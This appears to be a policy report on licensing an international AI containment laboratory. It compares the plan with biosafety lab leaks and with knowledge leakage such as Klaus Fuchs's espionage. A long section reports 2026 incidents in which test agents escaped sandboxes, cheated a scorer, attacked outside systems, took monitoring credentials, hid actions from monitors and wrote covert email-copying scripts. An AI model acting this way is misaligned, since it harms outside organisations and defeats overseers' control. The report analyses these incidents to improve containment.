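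In some biology experiments, the hazard appears during the work. Researchers who alter a virus to see whether it spreads more easily don't know beforehand what they will make, and much of this research takes place in BSL-3+ laboratories, a poorly defined category. The closest biological parallel to training a new model is therefore badly regulated, and the dual-use scores suggest that few governments have tried to regulate it.

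An AI system might behave differently during an inspection. A virus cannot, so if technicians test an air filter with harmless particles of the right size, the result will also hold for Ebola. Anthropic now warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that advanced systems may do much of the research behind their own risk assessments. In that case, it says, analysts should consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect. An accreditor would therefore have to work out how much of a safety case depends on work by the system under examination, or by a similar system trained in the same way, and give that work less weight.

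Like AI model weights, pathogens can be stolen and copied without detection. Only 17 of the 27 countries require laboratories to keep an inventory of dangerous pathogens, and even a perfect inventory wouldn't reveal that someone had taken a tiny sample and grown more. Weights are easier to take without leaving a trace, but officials can disable encrypted copies by destroying the keys, which they can't do to a virus. Knowledge is the hardest thing to contain in both fields. Anyone can download the genetic sequence of smallpox, and only two of the 27 countries require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous requests.

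Infected laboratory workers often become ill, which can reveal a containment failure. Ebola's symptoms appear within 21 days, so a laboratory can take its staff's temperature for three weeks after a torn suit and be fairly confident of the result. This warning isn't perfect, because some infections cause no symptoms and others look like ordinary flu, but AI has no equivalent. Stolen weights produce no such sign, and an agent that quietly weakened a safety test might leave nothing unusual to see.

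The facility would have to test its security deliberately, for instance by having inspectors try to smuggle out harmless marked files without warning the guards. If the guards caught 30 attempts out of 30, inspectors could say with 95% confidence that the guards miss fewer than about one in ten. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 attempts without a miss. These figures assume that real thieves are no cleverer than the inspectors, but a state's spies or a capable AI system may well be cleverer.

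### What a licence would have to specify

Officials have to assign tiers based on what they can know before training begins, which is the planned computation (adjusted for better methods), the tools the system will have, and the kind of experiment. A compute threshold alone would miss experiments with groups of agents. Any new model above a set scale should start in the top tier and move down only after outside reviewers agree. Biologists often take similar precautions with samples they haven't yet identified. Starting in the top tier would slow routine work, but a mistaken classification would usually waste money rather than release a system.

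WHO's experience suggests setting the required measures by fixed grade for buildings and case by case for experiments. Contractors need a specification years in advance, and inspectors from rival governments can check walls, cables and locks against a list. Experiments need individual approval because the same model weights are much less dangerous when a researcher examines them on an isolated machine than when they power an agent with tools. RAND's security levels could supply much of the list for buildings, with extra measures to guard against the AI system itself.

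An international body should accredit the building, and neither the laboratory nor its host should control that body. Anthropic has rewritten its own safety levels several times and published its reasons. A company may do that with a voluntary policy, but a licence holder could not be free to rewrite its own standards. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers would be a good starting point for choosing accreditors. Anthropic looks for people with relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and no dependence on its business. A separate panel could approve experiments, as in the Chinese arrangement. WHO's inspections of the smallpox sites show that rival countries will accept inspectors, though only for two sites and one virus that neither country is racing to improve.

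Three years is too long between renewals. If methods keep improving threefold each year, a laboratory licensed for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP could after three years train a model that would take 27 times as much computation today. Growth in effective computation, which counts better methods as well as more FLOP, could trigger renewal instead. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2024, requiring a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of accumulated improvements to a model. At the threefold rate, better methods alone would produce a fourfold increase in about 15 months. A new kind of experiment or a major change to the software should also require a review of the licence.

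Loss of the licence needs the most thought, because suspension leaves the dangerous material in the laboratory. When CDC suspended research with listed pathogens at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in 2019, partly because of problems with waste water treatment, the army still had secure freezers and trained staff to keep the pathogens safe. An AI licence would have to specify who guards the model weights during a suspension, who holds the decryption keys and when the keys must be destroyed. It should also allow a partial suspension that, for example, halts experiments with agents but lets other research continue.

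A regulator may hesitate to close the world's only laboratory of its kind, which is an argument for having several. The council behind the regulator may also deadlock, since the host country's allies would protect the site. If the licence expired unless members renewed it, a veto would close the laboratory instead of keeping it open. That is safer, but a country that was falling behind could easily use its veto to stop everyone else's research.

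## How often have high-containment laboratories leaked?

Having several licensed laboratories would make it easier to close one, but each would be another place from which an AI could escape. Biology has the longest record of how often laboratories leak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks of pathogens between 1901 and 2024. People in the surrounding community fell ill in 56 of them, and at least one person died in 29.

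### Smallpox and anthrax

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, in Somalia. A doctor mistook her rash for a drug reaction. She reached hospital on 24 August, and that evening Henry Bedson, the head of the smallpox laboratory, examined her samples and saw a pox virus. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Health officials traced and vaccinated close contacts, and no one else caught the disease.

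*Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) considered five possible sources. One was virus left in Parker's studio since 1966, when another photographer who worked there had caught smallpox at the start of an outbreak of 73 cases. Parker and Bedson were both dead, so the investigators couldn't interview them. They favoured the explanation that the virus had travelled up a ventilation duct. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book by the microbiologist Mark Pallen, reports Pallen's rival theory that Parker had gone into one of the pox laboratories. Magistrates dismissed a prosecution of the university, which maintained that the court had cleared it. However, an MP referred to the university's admission of liability in June 1980, according to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament's debates.

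The government's advisory group on dangerous pathogens had recommended approving the laboratory, and four of Shooter's six investigators belonged to that group. A body that accredits AI laboratories should not also investigate their accidents.

In early April 1979, workers at a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which made anthrax for a banned weapons programme, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent. The machines then ran for several hours without a replacement filter. Dhawan and colleagues give a toll of 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. Most of the victims lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Autopsies helped to disprove the meat explanation by finding anthrax in victims' lungs, which eating contaminated meat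 does not cause. A Russian magazine reported an accident that November, but the government did not admit it until 1992.

### SARS in three cities

SARS, a lung disease that killed almost 800 people, stopped spreading in July 2003. Over the next ten months it infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

The Singapore patient, a graduate student, was working in a level 3 laboratory in August 2003 with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with the SARS virus. Investigators found that the laboratory had poor records and defective equipment, and that the student had too little training. None of the 84 contacts caught the disease.

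In December a military scientist in a level 4 laboratory in Taipei found a leaking waste bag. He was hurrying to leave for a conference, so he cleaned up without proper protective equipment, disinfected the spill badly and flew to Singapore. Staff at the Taipei laboratory worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents. Officials traced 74 contacts and again found no further cases.

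The SARS leaks in Beijing were worse. A student at the National Institute of Virology, who did not work with SARS, fell ill with it in March 2004 and took a train home. Her mother, who looked after her, caught the disease and died. A nurse who treated the student also caught it and passed it to five other people. The authorities learned of the outbreak through the nurse and quarantined 747 people. A second researcher from the institute fell ill in April, and blood tests in May identified two students who had caught SARS there in February. Both had been in hospital at the time, so the institute may have known about their infections and kept quiet.

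That makes 11 cases from one institute. The official account suggests that a student took a sample out of containment believing the virus in it was dead, but nobody had checked that the solution used to kill it worked. Dhawan and colleagues describe the laboratory as level 3, while Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, list it as level 2.

### A drain, a box of vials and a vaccine factory

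On 3 August 2007 Britain confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in livestock on a farm in Surrey. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in nature, which pointed to nearby Pirbright, the only site in the country authorised to hold the virus. A government institute and the vaccine maker Merial shared the site, and each blamed the other. Virus had leaked from a damaged drain between Merial's plant and the institute's treatment works, and lorries probably carried contaminated mud to the farms. Managers had long known that the pipes were in poor condition. Inspectors missed an infected farm and lifted restrictions too early, so the disease returned in September. The outbreak reached eight premises, led to the slaughter of 1,578 animals and cost about £200 million.

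The United States had three laboratory safety failures in 2014, none of which made anyone ill. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes how CDC staff contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to another government laboratory, which discovered the mistake. CDC staff also failed to kill anthrax bacteria before passing them on. That July, people clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found vials labelled as smallpox, in boxes dated between 1946 and 1964. The vials had gone unnoticed for decades and were not part of the official US stock of the virus, one of only two in the world.

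The largest toll came from a leak at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in July and August 2019. The factory used expired disinfectant, so its exhaust gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria, which cause a long illness with fever, towards a veterinary institute downwind. Infections at the institute revealed the leak in November. A year later the city had found 10,528 infections among 68,571 people tested. No deaths were reported, but little official clinical data exists.

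The leaks at Sverdlovsk, Lanzhou and probably Pirbright came from production plants rather than research laboratories. At Pirbright, Merial grew the strain in batches of up to 10,000 litres, while the institute next door used tiny amounts. A licensed AI laboratory that began with experiments and later ran thousands of copies of a model for profit would make a similar shift from research to production, and its original safety record would be a poor guide to the new risk.

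### Why the 1977 influenza is only probable

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957 and reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. It infected millions, mostly people under about 25, who had never been exposed to it. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza mutates as it spreads, so the virus had almost certainly been kept in a freezer in the intervening years.

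Nobody has established how the 1977 H1N1 virus got out. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that researchers bred into weakened live vaccines. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* adds that WHO's experts had warned against live H1N1 vaccines in April 1976, after reports that several investigators planned to test them. A vaccine trial that went wrong would fit this evidence as well as a laboratory accident would, and Manheim and Lewis don't rule out deliberate release. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* describes the theories as still unconfirmed.

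Genetic evidence has also left investigators in doubt, and may have misled them. In 1995 an outbreak of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain used in local laboratories, which looked like proof of a leak. Almost the same virus reappeared in 2000, far from any laboratory that handled it, so it can apparently survive in nature with little change. Human influenza changes much faster, so the genetic evidence in the 1977 case is considerably stronger.

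### Counting infections and escapes

The most careful attempt at a count is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, a 2023 review in The Lancet Microbe by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues. They searched medical journals, two biosafety databases and an outbreak-reporting service for accounts in English, Chinese or German. They separated infections of laboratory workers and students from escapes, in which a pathogen got past its containment, and classed an escape as external if the pathogen got past the building's outer barrier.

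They found 309 infections and eight deaths. About half the infections were with one *Salmonella* strain, and 109 of those came from a single outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. They also found 16 escapes, 12 of them external, including the SARS, Pirbright, Lanzhou and 2014 cases.

The United States accounts for 77% of the infections but certainly doesn't have 77% of the world's laboratory accidents, so the totals are too low. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require anyone to report laboratory accidents. A worker who catches an illness that is already going round may never connect it with the laboratory, and one who does may not report it for fear of blame. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, covered three more years and found 712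 infections. Three years can't plausibly account for the difference, so much of it must come from how they searched and what they included.

Manheim and Lewis compiled 71 events involving especially dangerous pathogens, including a few deliberate attacks. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of them. Many of the others became known because a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, asked American universities for their accident records from 2003 to 2006. Only some of the universities answered. Manheim and Lewis call their list at best a generous underestimate.

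Journals and newspapers are more likely to report a death than a mild fever, so the share of infections that are fatal is probably lower than the 2.6% in Blacksell and colleagues' review.

### What went wrong

Blacksell and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 escapes to procedural errors and one, at Pirbright, to an engineering failure. They give no cause for the other five. "Procedural error" covers such different mistakes that the category is little help to someone designing a laboratory.

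Mislabelling is the most instructive cause of leaks. The Singapore student, the CDC's flu laboratory and the Beijing institute all handled something more dangerous than they thought. In 2005 a company sent thousands of laboratories in 18 countries test kits containing H2N2, the influenza that caused the 1957 pandemic and to which nobody born after 1968 has immunity. Containment works only when people know what they are handling. An AI facility may therefore be most vulnerable when it decides that a model is harmless enough to move to a less secure building, for example after researchers have trained a dangerous ability out of it. Outside review matters most for that decision.

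Poor maintenance caused the leaks at Sverdlovsk and Pirbright, and staff at both sites had already raised concerns about the filters or pipes. Accidents can also happen because people trust equipment too much. At Texas A&M University in 2006, a researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning a "foolproof" chamber for exposing animals to airborne germs. The same type of chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year.

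Concealment made these leaks harder to deal with, though it didn't cause any of them. Soviet doctors had to treat anthrax patients while officials insisted on the wrong explanation. In Beijing, raising the alarm over the February infections might have prevented the ones that followed. Laboratories have good reasons to hide accidents, since they may lose funding or their licence. A licensing body would therefore have to make reporting less damaging to them than silence. It could, for example, promise not to suspend a laboratory for an accident that the staff report within a day.

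Few of the known escapes began in top-level laboratories. Among the 16, only the Taipei escape clearly did, although the rules also required the highest containment for the waste in Pirbright's drains. Manheim and Lewis also list several accidents in top-level laboratories that each infected at most one person. A Russian researcher died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola, and a torn suit led to a possible anthrax exposure in Winnipeg in 2016.

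This is partly because there are few such laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 110 at level 4, compared with 3,515 at level 3. The 110 includes some that King's College London leaves out of its count of 69. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues offer a better comparison in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*. They analysed 1,126 incidents to see which led to deaths or to outbreaks of five or more cases, and found that higher containment was protective. This suggests that accidents in higher-containment laboratories do less damage, but a study of incidents that had already happened can't show that such accidents are rarer.

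### The arithmetic of many sites

Let *p* be the chance that one laboratory has a leak in a given year. It gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If leaks are independent and *p* stays the same, *n* laboratories all get through *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ

The inputs below are illustrative, and the period is 20 years.

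| Annual chance of a leak per site | One site | Three sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 87% |

One site with a 1% leak risk is about as likely to have a leak over the period as ten sites with a 0.1% risk each. For a network of ten to be as safe as a single central laboratory, each site would have to be ten times safer, and each would probably have less money and fewer good staff.

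The historical record gives only a rough idea of *p*. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number of level 4 laboratories at 38 around 2010. If that number had held throughout the 22 years that Blacksell and colleagues studied, the total would be 836 laboratory-years. One escape in that time is a rate of about 0.12% per laboratory per year, which gives ten sites a 21% chance of at least one leak over 20 years. If only one escape in five became public, the rate would be 0.6% and the chance about 70%. The estimate depends mostly on what share of escapes go unreported, which nobody knows.

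The assumption of independence is as doubtful for sites as it is for layers of security. Laboratories that buy the same equipment can fail for the same reason, as the Texas chamber suggests, and AI facilities running the same software or the same model would be even more alike. For a given *p* at each site, shared weaknesses make any leak less likely, but make it more likely that several sites will leak together. For AI that could be the worse outcome, since the sites could not make up for one another's failures.

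The formula also treats all leaks as equal. Officials contained SARS three times by tracing the patients' contacts. Copied model weights can't be traced this way, so an AI facility would need a much lower *p* than a virus laboratory to be equally safe.

### The case that laboratories are safe enough

Most containment failures harm nobody. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories told the CDC of 639 possible releases of listed pathogens. Eleven led to infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. Canada's national reporting system recorded 71 confirmed exposures in 2024, or 67.5 for every 1,000 licences, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes only nine exposure incidents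 that made anyone ill in those six years. Gloves, vaccines, quick treatment and luck usually stop an accident from becoming an outbreak.

*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that many experts consider the risk of an escape low where regulation is well developed and strictly enforced. Some laboratories, including the CDC's in Atlanta, which holds the American smallpox stock, have worked with the most dangerous viruses for decades without a known release into the community. But one laboratory's clean record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even a laboratory with a 5% chance of a leak each year would have about a one in five chance of going 30 years without one.

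Accidents have also led to better rules. China issued national regulations for pathogen laboratories in 2004, the year of the Beijing outbreak. After the test-kit mistake, the CDC and WHO told laboratories to destroy the H2N2 samples and recommended stricter containment. According to Hansard, the British government announced in 1979 that it would replace voluntary approval of its most dangerous laboratories with legally binding licences and review each laboratory every year. Inspectors who revisited the existing laboratories found that some needed immediate improvements.

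The improvements don't always come in time or go far enough. In 1973, five years before Janet Parker died, smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people, and Britain held a public inquiry. In 2015, a year after the CDC's anthrax mistake, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah turned out to have shipped live anthrax that its staff thought was dead.

Perhaps the most effective change after Birmingham was to cut the number of laboratories holding smallpox. WHO was already trying to persuade governments to reduce it to three or four, and eventually only two official laboratories were left. Nobody has reported a case of smallpox since 1978.

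## What do the AI containment failures of 2026 show?

AI has a shorter accident record than biology, but in 2026 several developers found that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The developers' reports and one outside investigation describe the two best-documented cases.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents ran their code in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many of which had no internet access but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. That server could reach the internet. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 26 May an agent had used the server to get online. Agents that should have been working alone came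 to use the notes as a message board.

A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alert to the message board and decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package server. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were online again.

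The test running that week was ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

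They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most had already found the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

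Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI learned of the attack nine days after it began, and started the investigation that uncovered these events 54 days after the first unintended internet access.

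METR independently examined only part of this story. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July, and used AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The history before July, including the missed warnings, comes from OpenAI's own report. A company has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but OpenAI may have left some out.

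### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. The tests ran in an environment built by a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet.

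One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of the company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

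The earliest of these cases dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. In a follow-up letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is fair, and it became stronger in August, when Anthropic discovered a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

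Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, but it later concluded that the models had reasoned their way towards believing that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

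In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The two are compatible, because the open connection made the harm possible and the models' behaviour determined its extent.

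### Meta, Google and a test that was online on purpose

Meta and Google have also reported hacking by their models, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe*. Axios reports that Meta's case occurred during pre-release testing. These cases show that the problem extends beyond two companies, but they reveal little about which barriers failed because neither news report describes how the tests were set up.

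On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test. This was not an escape, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The case is still evidence of how such a model behaves with a live connection, which matters to a facility that plans to test some agents on the real internet.

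### Pauses and new rules

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and that Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks. Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until testers accepted new conditions.

OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main research model had increasingly rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when their proper tools did not work. It also found that its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face had they been running on those tests. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved,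 use tools. When one of the most serious alerts comes in, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed and that each task can be solved. Testers should also have the model try to escape before the test, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A live monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted scope.

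In September, despite OpenAI's first round of improvements after July, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, called the improvements insufficient. This time the company had teams of agents attack its research environment before restarting training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

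Training resumed on 1 October after repairs, with internet access barred. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while evading its monitors. This assurance is narrow because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used several difficult steps in sequence.

On 22 October the outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

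California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company ignored earlier warnings and admitted internally to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented and says the state singled it out for a risk the whole industry shares. Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to *‘Significant loss of control’* in the Hindustan Times.

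### The scientists' letter and LeCun's objection

On 13 October, 463 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on containment. The signatories included Stuart Russell and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked developers to adopt strong containment immediately for any AI capable of cyberattacks, starting by cutting such systems off from outside networks. They also called for an international body to set standards for containment methods that would eventually allow more access, including internet connections. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and in time make them public.

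*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* notes that the signatories also blamed poor security. They described some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were primarily engineering failures and not evidence of an existential risk from AI.

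LeCun is right about much of this. An open connection that nobody had checked is an engineering failure, and so is an alert that staff saw and let pass. But in the July case, the agents found and combined flaws that OpenAI did not know about in a sandbox it had tested and validated. Unlike a badly built bridge, the system was looking for weaknesses. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A handful of incidents with limited damage can't settle whether it foreshadows a catastrophe.

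The letter's signatories want laboratories to be isolated, and LeCun's position supports this too. If he is right, the remedy is better engineering, and an isolated building is an obvious part of that. He and the signatories would probably disagree more about the registry, because existing computer security rules might be enough if the failures are ordinary.

### What carries over to a licensed facility

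No company had built its test environment to the Level 5 standard. In a Level 5 facility, Anthropic's models could not have reached the internet, and OpenAI's agents could not have used the route they took to Hugging Face. An inspector can also confirm that a cable is absent more easily than that a setting is correct. The breaches of outside organisations are therefore weak evidence against a purpose-built laboratory.

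What happened inside OpenAI is stronger evidence. Agents in a sealed laboratory would still need software packages from an internal server, and they could use that server as a message board or attack the machines next to it without an internet connection. Even if the weights stayed safe in their enclaves, agents that seized the surrounding computers could falsify experiments or disable the alarms. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. The facility would have to keep its logs and alarms on separate machines, with separate passwords, where no agent could write to them.

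In July, Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew of it. If agents took over part of an isolated laboratory, no outside company would notice, and discovery would depend entirely on the staff and the inspectors. OpenAI's staff saw the signs in May and June and did not stop the work. Inspectors might therefore need to be required, not just allowed, to stop an experiment when such signs appear.

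The laboratory would also do more of the riskiest kind of work, because researchers studying a dangerous tendency would often have to leave off the safeguards used in public products. OpenAI and Anthropic left them off in their own tests to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

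Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory that ran 10,000 similar tests a month with no better containment would see one roughly every ten weeks. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic did not say how many of those runs really had an open connection, its search missed some transcripts, and the tests told models to hack. But unlike biologists working with Ebola, AI laboratories can repeat a test thousands of times, which makes a rare behaviour a regular event.

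OpenAI and Anthropic were among the best-resourced operators, yet their containment failed because of simple mistakes. A new international laboratory would probably have less experience and fewer engineers, but it would have no product to launch, so it could run fewer agents and check each test before starting it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will take years and that AI capabilities will advance faster than computer security. A ban would slow those advances, giving the laboratory's engineers a chance to catch up. Until they did, the laboratory would be safer studying models that its staff were confident could not escape on their own.

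## How does know-how get out of a restricted research programme?

A laboratory that prevented every breakout like those of 2026, when AI systems reached computers they were not supposed to reach, could still weaken the ban. Its staff would gain know-how there, and some would later change jobs, speak at conferences or work for a foreign government.

Besides model weights and training methods, people who leave the programme could take two less obvious things with them. One is negative results, the record of what a laboratory tried without success, which spare a rival the same failures. The other is the knowledge that something works, which assures a rival that the effort will pay off.

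Even negative results are useful to someone with few chips. Suppose a government cheating on the ban knows of 20 plausible ways to train a much stronger model, only one of which works, and has enough chips to try five. It has a 25% chance of success. If it learns that ten of the methods failed in the licensed laboratory, the chance rises to 50%.

A halt in publication can reveal that a secret programme exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet bomb programme.

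### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who worked on the British bomb project and then at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, he admitted to spying for the Soviet Union from 1942. The Nuclear Museum adds that he passed on detailed information about the hydrogen bomb. American codebreakers exposed him only in 1949, when they decrypted Soviet cables, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

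Estimates of how much time Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviet bomb programme are fairly similar. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Flerov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, credited the spies with saving "one or two years at most" in an interview in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. Dean might have liked to blame a spy for the Soviet success, and Flerov would have wanted the credit for his colleagues, so their agreement is reassuring.

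The saving was modest because the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium and the conventional explosives, as Flerov pointed out. Soviet scientists said the intelligence mainly kept them from pursuing approaches that wouldn't work, so negative results were an important part of what Fuchs gave them.

History Today describes a year or two as insignificant in a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. That much time would matter more in AI, since Scher and colleagues thought the United States led China by roughly six months.

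Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a facility like MAGIC could keep its secrets, since the US military maintained strict secrecy from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people took part. The project did keep its secrets from the public and Germany, but not from the Soviet Union, which would become America's main rival.

Only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, according to Dean, and Fuchs had known all of it. Scher and colleagues quote a 2025 estimate by David Luan, who ran an AI research laboratory at Amazon, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to develop a leading model with a very large computing budget. If each of 150 people independently had a 0.5% chance of ever passing on what they knew, the chance that at least one of them did would be 53%.

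### A. Q. Khan's sixteen days

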